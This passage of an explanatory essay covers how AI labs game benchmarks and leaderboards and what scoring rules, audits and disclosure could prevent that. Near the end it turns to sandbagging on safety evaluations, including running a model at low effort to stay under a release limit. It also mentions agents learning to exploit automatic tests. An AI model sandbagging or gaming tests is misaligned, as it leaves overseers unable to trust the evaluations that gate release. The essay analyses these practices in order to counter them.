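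This time OpenAI named no replacement and called for new tests written by experienced developers. Keeping tests private would reduce contamination, but the tests could still be badly written, and outsiders would find the flaws harder to spot. Ganhotra proposes that leaderboards publish a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks, so readers can see how much a model's lead depends on doubtful tasks.

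### Drawing tasks at random

Secret questions don't stop a lab from training only for the kinds of task it expects. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models an evaluator who knows some of the tasks that matter to users and a lab that may know others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the lab can ignore everything else. If the evaluator instead draws tasks at random after the lab has finished its model, the lab does best by preparing for every task it thinks might come up. Those can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of, as long as the lab doesn't realise the evaluator has missed them. A lab that correctly guesses which tasks the evaluator knows about can prepare for only those.

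The lab learns more about the range every time the evaluator publishes results. Suppose the evaluator draws $k$ tasks in each of $t$ rounds, out of $F$ tasks that matter. Truong and colleagues show that, if the lab starts with an accurate idea of what matters and the evaluator never corrects its own blind spots, the loss to users is at most

$$4B \times \frac{kt}{kt + F}$$

where $B$ is the largest difference that any task can show between two models. With 400 tasks and 20 draws a round, this limit reaches half its maximum after 20 rounds. With four draws a round, it reaches only a sixth. But a score from four tasks has more than twice the sampling error of a score from 20, so the evaluator has to choose between a noisy ranking and one that labs learn to predict.

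The evaluator can partly avoid this choice by adding new kinds of task, for example after users report failures that the test missed. In simulations using questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely updated them. Truong and colleagues point out that many benchmarks work this way.

Updating is slow, though. HELM, a leaderboard that combines many benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year. Keeping a test private makes it harder to game, but also harder for the public to check. U.S. News faced the same trade-off when it chose its law school weights after seeing the data.

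### Tune-before-test

Older benchmarks limited narrow training by supplying a fixed training set along with the test, so every model trained on the same data. Benchmarks for language models usually supply only the test, and each lab chooses its own training data. Moritz Hardt, who designed the Ladder with Avrim Blum, believes benchmarks can be repaired, according to Quanta Magazine. One repair he has helped develop is tune-before-test, in which the evaluator gives every model the same practice before scoring it.

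Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had already found that such practice can remove a head start that some models have. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, studied whether it would also discourage labs from seeking one. In their game, each lab has a model of a certain underlying quality and decides how much effort $e_i$ to spend on extra training for the benchmark. Its payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of that effort:

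$$U_i = R_{\text{rank}(i)} - c(e_i)$$

Suppose lab A has a slightly better model than lab B, and first place is worth $10 million more than second. B can overtake A by spending $1 million on practice, so it does. A then spends a little more to retake the lead, and B responds. Eventually retaking the lead would cost more than first place is worth, so one lab stops spending. The other lab no longer needs to spend so much and cuts back, which makes it worthwhile for its rival to start again. No pair of budgets exists that both labs would want to keep, so there is no equilibrium.

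Chen and colleagues prove that this happens whenever some lab can overtake the model just above its own for less than the higher place is worth. If overtaking costs at least that much everywhere on the leaderboard, then in the only equilibrium no lab trains for the benchmark and the models rank by underlying quality.

The paper concludes that current benchmarks generally have no equilibrium. This conclusion depends on a higher rank being valuable to labs and on overtaking a competitor taking little effort, but the paper does not measure how much a higher rank is worth to a lab. The proof also assumes that each lab chooses a definite amount of effort rather than picking at random among several.

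Tune-before-test makes overtaking more expensive because practice has diminishing returns. Once the evaluator has given both models plenty of practice, B might need another $15 million worth to overtake A, and it would no longer be worth trying. The proof needs four conditions:

- With equal practice, a better model gets a higher score.
- Practice helps less and less, and scores eventually level off.
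- A weaker model doesn't find it easier to catch up at higher scores than at lower ones.
- Each additional unit of practice costs a lab at least as much as the one before.

The game also gives each model a single underlying quality, which is a strong simplification when one model is better at coding and another at writing.

### From 18 steps to 384,668

In a case study, Chen and colleagues used five sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 and treated the larger models as better. They trained each one on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, using eight examples per training step, and fitted a curve to each model's progress. Without tune-before-test, one of the models would need only 18 extra steps to overtake the next larger one. If the evaluator first gave every model 3,000 steps, a model would need at least 384,668 more to overtake a larger one.

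Much less tuning might be enough in practice. Chen and colleagues estimate that if a higher place were worth as much to a lab as 1,000 steps of training, about four steps of tuning would remove the incentive to overtake another lab.

The figure of 384,668 steps is a projection from curves that cover only the first 3,000 steps, about 1/128 of that length, so the direction of the result is much more reliable than the number. The five models also came from the same family and had probably had similar amounts of practice, so the case study doesn't test whether tuning can correct an unfair head start.

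### Would it work for closed models and agents?

Tune-before-test requires the evaluator to change a model's parameters, which is easy with an open-weights model. With a closed model, the lab would have to let the evaluator train it on the lab's servers, and the evaluator would have to trust the lab to carry out the training as requested. The evaluator also needs suitable practice material, and the result can depend heavily on the material it picks.

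In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that accuracy on a set of mathematics problems varied by more than 16% with the choice of practice data. They developed a form of practice that needs only one question with a known answer. The model practises on that question, then answers each test question many times and is rewarded for giving its most common answer, so the evaluator never has to reveal the correct answers to the test. Results varied by less than 1% with the choice of the first question.

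They compared a base model, which has had only general training, with versions of it that other researchers had trained further for mathematical reasoning. The specialised versions' published scores were an average of 27 percentage points higher. After the practice, the gap almost disappeared. However, one version trained on the output of a much stronger model stayed ahead, so the method doesn't simply make all models look alike.

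Wang and Heckel attribute most of the lost lead to familiarity with the task. But the practice they give models before the test is itself reinforcement learning, and it may teach the base model some of what the specialised versions had already learned. Customers receive the model without this extra training, so they benefit if a lab has made it work well straight away. Tune-before-test can erase that benefit from the score. The method is therefore more useful to researchers comparing what models could learn to do than to a company choosing a model to use now.

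Tune-before-test would be harder still to apply to agent tasks. Treating the most common answer as correct works for mathematics problems, but two agents that fix the same software fault will rarely write identical code. An evaluator could instead reward the agent for passing automatic tests, but the agent might then learn to exploit the tests. The evaluator would also need separate tasks for practice and scoring, and many agent benchmarks have few tasks. No published study seems to have tried tune-before-test on long agent tasks.

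Labs can also tailor training to a benchmark long before the stage that Chen and colleagues model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to choose the text a model first learns from. The researchers score a sample of 10 million documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, train a classifier to predict scores for billions of others, and keep the best matches. Even the top documents were only moderately similar to the questions, so a search for copied test items would probably miss this kind of targeting. If the model learns something lasting from the selected text, it should keep its advantage under tune-before-test. That would be fair if the benchmark covers what users need, but if the benchmark is narrow, a model could still rank high without being good at much else.

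### Averages and win rates

A leaderboard that combines several tests can also reduce the benefit of training for just one of them by changing how it adds up the results. In the example below, three models take five tests. Model C is last on every test and does especially badly on the fifth. Its developer then trains it on the fifth test's questions until it scores 100% on that test.

| | Tests 1–4 (each) | Test 5 | Average score | Wins against the other two |
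|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 80 | 80.0 | 10 of 10 |
| Model B | 78 | 78 | 78.0 | 5 of 10 |
| Model C | 76 | 40 | 68.8 | 0 of 10 |
| Model C after training on test 5 | 76 | 100 | 80.8 | 2 of 10 |

C now ranks first by average score but still last by mean win rate, which measures how often a model beats each of the others. To come first by that measure, C would have to train on four of the five tests, which would give it eight wins to A's six. Training on three would give it six wins to A's seven.

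*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, by Polina Gordienko and colleagues, applies this reasoning to two real sets of results. For an average score, the developer does best to train on the tests where its model has the most to gain. If $G_{(1)}$ is the largest possible gain, $G_{(2)}$ the next largest and so on, it needs the smallest $k$ for which

$$G_{(1)} + G_{(2)} + \dots + G_{(k)} \ge m\Delta$$

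where $m$ is the number of tests and $\Delta$ is the gap to the leader's average. In the example, C trails by 11.2 points over five tests, so it has to gain 56 points, and the fifth test alone offers 60.

| Typical number of tests a developer must train on to come first | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
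| Majority of tests against each rival | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

These medians cover all the models, including many far behind the leader. A close rival needs much less. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could rank first by average score after training on at most five subjects. Only one could by mean win rate, and it must be the model already in first place, which needs no training. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, about 1% of models could do the same by average score and 0.5% by mean win rate.

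The calculation assumes that training on a test gives a perfect score and never makes the model worse at anything else. In practice, training on leaked questions often achieves less, so all the numbers probably overstate how easy gaming is. The comparison between the rules is more useful than the numbers.

Gordienko and colleagues also prove that when a leaderboard ranks by mean win rate, finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on can be extremely hard for a computer. That offers little protection, because ordinary software found the exact answer for both of these benchmarks.

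Mean win rate also has drawbacks. It ignores the size of a lead, so a model that is slightly better on most tests beats one that is far better on a few. HELM originally used it, but a newer HELM leaderboard switched to average scores in 2025 because mean win rate depends on which models are compared and can change with tiny differences in scores. An operator therefore has to decide whether it is more worried about labs training on its tests or about an unstable ranking.

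### Weighting the questions

Most benchmarks count every question equally. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapted Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of the teacher and the bonus to ask how much each question should count. With a single question, the best weight is

$$v = \frac{xw}{x + rs}$$

where $w$ is the value to society of doing better on it, $x$ is how readily a lab's spending improves the result, $s$ is the noise in the measurement and $r$ is the lab's dislike of risk. Take two questions that are equally valuable, with $w$ and $r$ both equal to 1. If the first has $x = 4$ and $s = 1$, its weight is 0.8. If the second has $x = 1$ and $s = 4$, its weight is 0.2. A noisy question is a poor incentive because a lab may improve its model and see no reward.

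The rule for a whole benchmark has the same form, $v^* = (M + r\Sigma)^{-1}Mw$. It uses a matrix $M$ because training for one question often helps with others, and $\Sigma$ represents the noise.

Haupt and colleagues estimated the value of test questions using a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with. They used an AI model to match questions from several standard benchmarks to kinds of work. Few questions matched work that people wanted AI both to take over and to help with. Every mathematics question in the comparison fit the workers' preferences less well than at least one general-knowledge question.

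They also estimated the cheapest way to improve the result on each question. Training on example answers was cheapest for half of the questions, while more general training was cheapest for 14%, at a typical cost 29 times as high. If every question counts equally, labs have a reason to concentrate on the cheap half, even if the other questions matter more.

Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that workers' preferences leave out those of consumers, students and scientists. A mathematician would probably object to the result. The cost and noise estimates come from models far smaller than today's best. The study also does not calculate a full set of weights, so nobody yet knows how a real leaderboard would change.

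The approach has a more basic weakness as a defence against gaming, because it rewards a higher score whether or not the AI model has improved. It can stop labs from neglecting valuable questions, but it would reward a lab that memorised the answers to them. Somebody also has to decide which questions count as valuable, which gives labs a new formula to lobby over.

### Copies of the same model

On Arena, a lab can benefit from entering the same model twice and being judged by the copy that happens to score higher. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, by Chris Hays and colleagues at MIT, estimates the benefit using simulations based on Arena's scores from January 1, 2026. One extra copy lifted some models by seven places or more. The gains were largest on specialised leaderboards, such as the one for coding, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average. The top models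 gained almost nothing, partly because they had few places to climb.

Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank, which requires each lab to rank its own models from best to worst. If a model scores higher than one the lab ranked above it, the operator lowers its score to match. In Cohere's experiment, for example, two identical copies of a model scored 1052 and 1069. At present, the lab's best score is 1069. Under the proposed rule, the lab would have to rank one copy first without knowing which will score higher. If it picks the copy that gets 1069, it keeps that score, but if it picks the other, both copies get 1052. On average, it does no better than if it had entered a single copy.

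The operator doesn't have to identify copies, which would be hard with closed models. In the simulations, the average gain from copying fell to about zero. A few models still rose by up to two places, because an extra entry changes the competition for everyone. The final ranking was also more accurate than under the present method, even when labs made moderate mistakes in ranking their own models.

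A lab might also misrank its models on purpose. Suppose it has a closed model and a slightly weaker open one, and only the open one has a chance of leading a list. If the lab truthfully ranks the closed model higher, an unlucky score for that model would lower the open one's position too, so the lab may claim the open one is better. The operator can prevent this by applying the rule separately within each list, but the same two models might then appear in different orders on different lists. Another version of the rule ignores the lab's ranking wherever the votes are clear enough.

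The proof assumes that a lab enters all its models at once. On a live leaderboard, a lab could enter a copy, wait for its score, then enter another copy ranked above the first, and repeat this until one gets a lucky score. An operator could make labs fix their rankings in advance or limit how often they add models, but Hays and colleagues leave this problem to future work. The rule also wouldn't stop a lab from collecting conversation data from every model it enters, or from entering models under another company's name, much as the Ladder may fail against a contestant with several accounts.

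### The proposals against the six kinds of gaming

| Kind of gaming | Hidden and changing tests | Tune-before-test | Mean win rate | Question weights | You-Rank-We-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reporting | Helps if the operator runs the test | Helps if the evaluator controls the tuning | No effect | No effect | No effect, and labs can misrank their own models |
| Reclassification | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
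| Choosing who is counted | No effect if the lab submits a special version | No effect if the lab submits a special version | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Selective reporting | Helps if the operator publishes every score | No effect | No effect | No effect | Removes most of the gain from extra copies, but not from private tests |
| Narrow effort | Prevents memorising; random draws broaden training until labs learn the range | Strong in theory, tested only on small open models | Labs must train on more of the tests | Steers effort to valued questions, but can't detect false improvement | No effect |
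| Pressure on the ranker | Secrecy could hide favours | No effect | No effect | Gives labs more to lobby over | No effect |

Some of these measures conflict, so an operator can't simply adopt them all. Mean win rate makes it harder to gain from training on a few tests, but it gives a lab a new reason to enter extra models, since each entry changes the other models' win rates. You-Rank-We-Rank doesn't fully solve this problem, because it corrects only the scores of the lab's own models. Tune-before-test conflicts with secrecy. The practice tasks have to resemble the test, so an evaluator who tunes a closed model on the lab's servers shows the lab what kind of test is coming.

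## Would outside audits and disclosure rules work for AI evaluation?

A better scoring rule can't stop a lab from submitting a special version of its model or hiding a bad result. Preventing either requires a rule about what the lab must disclose or an outsider with enough access to check. Regulators and rankers have tried both approaches on universities and hospitals, with mixed results.

### Publishing every private test

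*The Leaderboard Illusion* proposed that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each lab to perhaps three variants at a time. With 1,000 votes per variant, the best of three equally good variants would score about 9 points too high by luck, compared with 22 for the best of 27. But a lab could test three variants, wait for the results and test three more, and after nine rounds it could still choose the best of 27. Arena would need to limit the total number of variants tested for each release, or publish every score so that readers could count them.

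A milder option is for Arena to list each test's date, codename and settings in a register that becomes public once the lab releases a model. If a new model scores 1450 and the register shows that it was the best of 27 variants, a cautious reader would subtract about 22 points. That would be too much if the variants differed in quality, but readers currently have no number from which to estimate a correction.

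The closest hospital precedent is New York's register of bypass operations, which works because the state can check hospitals' reports against its other databases. Arena also has its own record of private tests because it runs them, so it could keep a complete register with little extra work. Nobody has a second record of the tests a lab runs internally, so a lab could try a benchmark with 50 different prompts and register only one run. A rule covering those tests would rely on the lab's word, as U.S. News relied on college officials' signatures, which didn't stop Columbia from submitting inaccurate data.

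A ban on withdrawing scores resembles the American Bar Association's requirement that law schools account for all their graduates, including the unemployed ones. That requirement made it harder to leave out graduates with poor outcomes, although schools could still improve their figures by hiring their own graduates. The limit on variants has no close precedent, since a hospital can't repeat a year and report the best result. The nearest case is probably the choice colleges had in 2023 between two sources of faculty data, and nobody measured how many exploited it.

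Labs can reasonably object that immediate publication would show competitors what they are working on. They might also move their tests to paid panels of raters, from which outsiders would learn nothing. Delaying publication until release deals with the first problem but only partly with the second.

### Is the released model the one that was tested?

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 with a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI released o3 the following April, and TechCrunch reported that it scored about 10% on Epoch AI's own test. The two tests used different versions of the problem set, and OpenAI had probably allowed more computing power for its own test. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that had tested the December version on its own puzzles, said the released model was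 different. Even if the December score was accurate, it could mislead customers, who could only use the April model.

An operator can reduce this problem by retesting. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* marks preview results as unofficial, separates verified results from community ones, and notes when a model is due for retesting after release. The lab could still change the model later under the same name, so an operator should also test on unannounced days through an ordinary customer account. These tests would expose such changes in roughly the way payroll records exposed nursing homes that brought in extra staff around inspections.

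A cryptographic commitment could catch a switch without a second test. Before the test, the lab feeds the file containing the model's parameters, $W$, and a long random number, $r$, into a hash function, which turns any input into a short string:

$$h = H(W, r)$$

The lab publishes $h$. Changing even one parameter produces a different $h$, and finding another file that gives the same $h$ is practically impossible. If the lab later releases $W$ and $r$, anyone can repeat the calculation and check whether the released model is the one the operator tested. For an open-weights model like Maverick, this check would take minutes.

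Committing to a model file works much less well for closed models, because outsiders can't check the commitment against a file they don't have. The lab could commit to one model and serve another. Zero-knowledge proofs, a newer technique, let a lab prove that the committed model produced a particular answer without revealing its parameters, but generating the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. The commitment also has to cover the system prompt, tools and effort level, since any of these can change the score. And unless the leaderboard operator publishes every commitment, a lab could commit to 27 variants and later reveal only the best.

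*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaderboards that nobody can alter after the fact. Reviewers lock in hidden verdicts before any are revealed, so they can't copy one another. The system stores the decisions on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Its proof of correctness allows for up to 30% malicious participants. But a permanent record preserves false entries as well as true ones, and the system was 72.4% accurate in tests, so its reviewers would still get many cases wrong.

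The council that runs the law school entrance test offered a simpler solution to a similar problem when it began certifying students' scores itself. A leaderboard operator that runs an open-weights model on its own machines likewise knows exactly which model it tested.

### Who runs the tests, and who pays them?

| Evaluator | Main source of money | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Investors, and sales to labs and other companies | Public models and codenamed unreleased ones |
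| Artificial Analysis | Sales of data and analysis to businesses | Public models and some early releases |
| Epoch AI | Donations, plus projects for AI companies and others | Mostly public models |
| ARC Prize | Donations | Public models and some previews |
| METR | Donations, with free use of labs' models | Unreleased models and, by agreement, internal records |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | Unreleased models, by agreement |

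Arena has the clearest conflict of interest, since it sells analyses to the labs it ranks. If one lab supplied a tenth of Arena's $100 million in annualised revenue, losing it would cost Arena $10 million a year. This doesn't mean Arena changes scores, but if it published the names of its large customers, outsiders could check whether those labs rise faster than others, as frequent customers of QS did in its university ranking.

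Epoch AI gets most of its money from donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $48 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI has also done projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it asks for full editorial independence over whatever it can publish. It invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate. To meet it, an evaluator with a broad portfolio has to check whether that portfolio includes the labs it tests.

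METR says it has not accepted money from AI companies and turns down donations from frontier labs' employees. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. A lab therefore has little influence over METR's budget, but it can still refuse METR access.

Nursing homes don't pay the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) and can't refuse its requests for records. AI evaluators lack this combination of independent funding and guaranteed access. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, is publicly funded but needs labs' agreement to get early access to their models.

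### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems and, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, owns them and can see the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the arrangement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement the next month. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. An Epoch AI contractor then complained publicly, and Epoch AI apologised. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally.

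Epoch AI was still finalising a holdout set of 50 problems, whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, to check whether models had memorised solutions to the other 250. A model that had memorised them should do worse on the holdout. But if a model scores around 25%, chance alone can produce a gap of about 13 points between the two groups, so the comparison would reveal only heavy contamination. OpenAI also received the statements of the 50 holdout problems and could have had them solved.

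Nobody has shown that OpenAI did any of this, but Epoch AI conceded that exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in OpenAI's FrontierMath results. It promised to own its future benchmarks and offer labs equal access. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) now includes a note about OpenAI's funding and access with the scores. That is better than finding out from a contractor, but readers still have to decide how much to discount the result.

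### What METR could establish inside Anthropic

METR's access to Anthropic grew quickly in 2026. To test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) had ten working days of access to the model and Anthropic's own scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. Anthropic could also have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it made no redactions. METR has also published unwelcome findings, judging in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

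A much deeper investigation ran from August 12 to October 29. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the six equipment and desks. They interviewed about 15 staff and examined internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They studied how much faster Anthropic was improving its models rather than whether its advertised scores were accurate, but they relied heavily on benchmark results that no outsider could reproduce.

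METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the public evidence. On a composite of many benchmarks, the models' scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when other developers' models were included, possibly because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, or because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

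A reader with only those numbers could accept that progress had sped up but might doubt that it had doubled. METR had more evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

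Access did let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

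The same method would suit benchmark claims. An evaluator could compare a launch announcement with all of the lab's results and report how many unfavourable ones the announcement omitted, without publishing any of them. Anthropic's 212 scores for Mythos 5.1 show that a lab can hand over such a list. The evaluator would still need a way to find results the lab left off the list.

The lab keeps considerable control in this kind of arrangement. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Cotra (2026), who worked at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators must publish their evidence so that outsiders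 can judge them. Otherwise, labs could pick friendly evaluators without anyone noticing.

Temple's business school is the nearest precedent. The law firm the university brought in did not establish whether anyone had ordered the false reporting, but prosecutors, who could compel testimony, later convicted the dean. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts Anthropic's redactions as a condition of getting any report, but suggests that Congress subpoena the company for the redacted material.

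Evaluators can publish everything when the test contains no company secrets. In October, First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, gave five AI systems ten research problems and 24 hours. Thirty experts graded the anonymised solutions, and the project published the problems, solutions, code, referee reports and costs. The best system solved nine problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven. A two-problem gap is weak evidence of which system is better, but anyone can check the grading. First Proof can reveal its problems because it writes new ones for each round.

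### The new commitments

In September, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have those standards to check against.

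According to The Next Web, the six countries and ten companies that signed the Paris Call in November promised outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines. As reported, both agreements deal with safety, and neither would require anyone to check a coding score in a launch announcement.

Cotra doubts that safety audits can work like ordinary audits yet, because labs' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify and researchers have no settled way of measuring the risk. Benchmark claims are much easier to verify: an auditor can test "This model scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with these settings" in a few days. The accord's auditors could add such checks with little extra work, but someone would have to request them.

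Hospitals are a discouraging precedent for audits paid for by the audited institution. Most American hospitals pay the Joint Commission, a private accreditor, to inspect them, and Medicare accepts its verdict. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, looked at 500 accredited hospitals that state inspectors had also visited. The state inspectors had found serious deficiencies at 157, and the Joint Commission had missed the problems at 123 of those. Some deficiencies may have arisen between the two visits, but the misses came to light only because inspectors whom the hospitals didn't pay had rechecked a sample.

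The European Union's AI Act is more demanding. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and keep documentation for regulators. Regulators can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include supplying misleading information. These rules cover a benchmark score if the company puts it in those documents, but not if it appears only in an advertisement. Regulators may still miss a misleading score in the documents, as the federal government did with the disputed spending figure Columbia reported to it. California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, does cover public statements, but only those about catastrophic risk.

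### Could a false score bring a lawsuit?

Ordinary advertising law already applies to benchmark claims. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing on general text had found it 53% accurate. The order stopped Workado from making claims it couldn't support but imposed no fine, so a lab that expected similar treatment would have little to fear beyond bad publicity.

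Customers could also sue. Columbia's former students obtained a settlement, but they could argue that they had paid for a rank they could not test. A company that tried a model for a month before buying it would find that argument harder to make. Competing labs might have stronger cases, since federal law lets businesses sue over a rival's false advertising and the labs have the expertise to rerun the tests. But they might hesitate to sue if it would invite the same scrutiny of their own announcements.

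Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 exposed it to claims from shareholders. Shareholders would generally have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement, that the statement mattered to investors, and that they lost money when the truth came out. They don't have to prove intent if the false statement is in a document used to sell shares in a public offering, so an invented score would be riskier for the company in a prospectus than in a blog post.

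A stock market listing isn't a strong safeguard, though. Meta was a listed company when it advertised the score of an unreleased version of Maverick, and no regulator is known to have penalised it. Its announcement mentioned the experimental version, which would have made a fraud case difficult. One misleading score is also unlikely to have much effect on the share price of such a large company.

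Selective reporting would be harder still to punish. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that investors can sue under the main federal securities fraud rule over half-truths but not over pure silence. A lab may have told a half-truth if it calls its model "the best at coding" while hiding several coding tests on which rivals scored higher, but probably hasn't if it ran 20 tests, lists ten accurate scores and makes no broader claim.

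## What changes when a score sets a limit instead of awarding a prize?

AI labs want high scores on leaderboards, but they may want low scores on tests that can delay a model's release. Some labs' published safety frameworks create this incentive. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. If tests find such a capability, the lab has to add protections or delay the release, and either costs money. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, pointed out that such commitments rely on accurate evaluations.

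Sandbagging means deliberately scoring below true ability. In the earlier notation, $M = G + \xi$, gaming a leaderboard raises $\xi$ and sandbagging lowers it. Lowering a score is much easier than raising it, because giving a wrong answer requires neither ability nor a leak. A lab can also get a lower score without deliberately wrong answers, by running the model at lower effort. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis index at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, and both scores are genuine. A lab would advertise the 58, but a safety limit of 50 would give it a reason to submit the 35.

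In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about which score a limit should use.

### Perplexity

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems, writing code and being a useful assistant. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, and labs usually calculate it after pretraining.

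Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model had given them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{4}\times\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^{-1/3} = 64^{1/3} = 4$$

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Labs often report its natural logarithm, here about 1.39, and call it log-perplexity or pretraining loss.

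*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports values on this logarithmic scale of about 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for more recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the drop is equivalent to going from a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens to a choice among fewer than 2.3.

### OpenAI's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released those figures on November 22. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict text, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. Perplexity could therefore serve as a shared measure of general ability, even when AI does much of the development work. Publishing the figures helps OpenAI's competitors, but Pachocki considered shared safety measures more urgent.

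Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking models to work less well by then. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within each one until they can understand and monitor their models better. One possible condition for lifting a limit is a successor to today's practice of monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In September, he had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*).

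Pachocki acknowledged that labs' scores are hard to compare. David Manheim, who co-wrote the taxonomy of Goodhart effects described earlier, explained one reason in a post (Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/16, its per-token perplexity is 16 when the word is one token, but 4 when the word is two tokens with probabilities of 1/4 each. The model has predicted the word equally well in both cases. A simple comparison would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Measuring perplexity per character on a shared set of texts would mostly solve this.

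*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured perplexity. Mowshowitz doubted that, but noted that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of unseen text.

### Anthropic's reply

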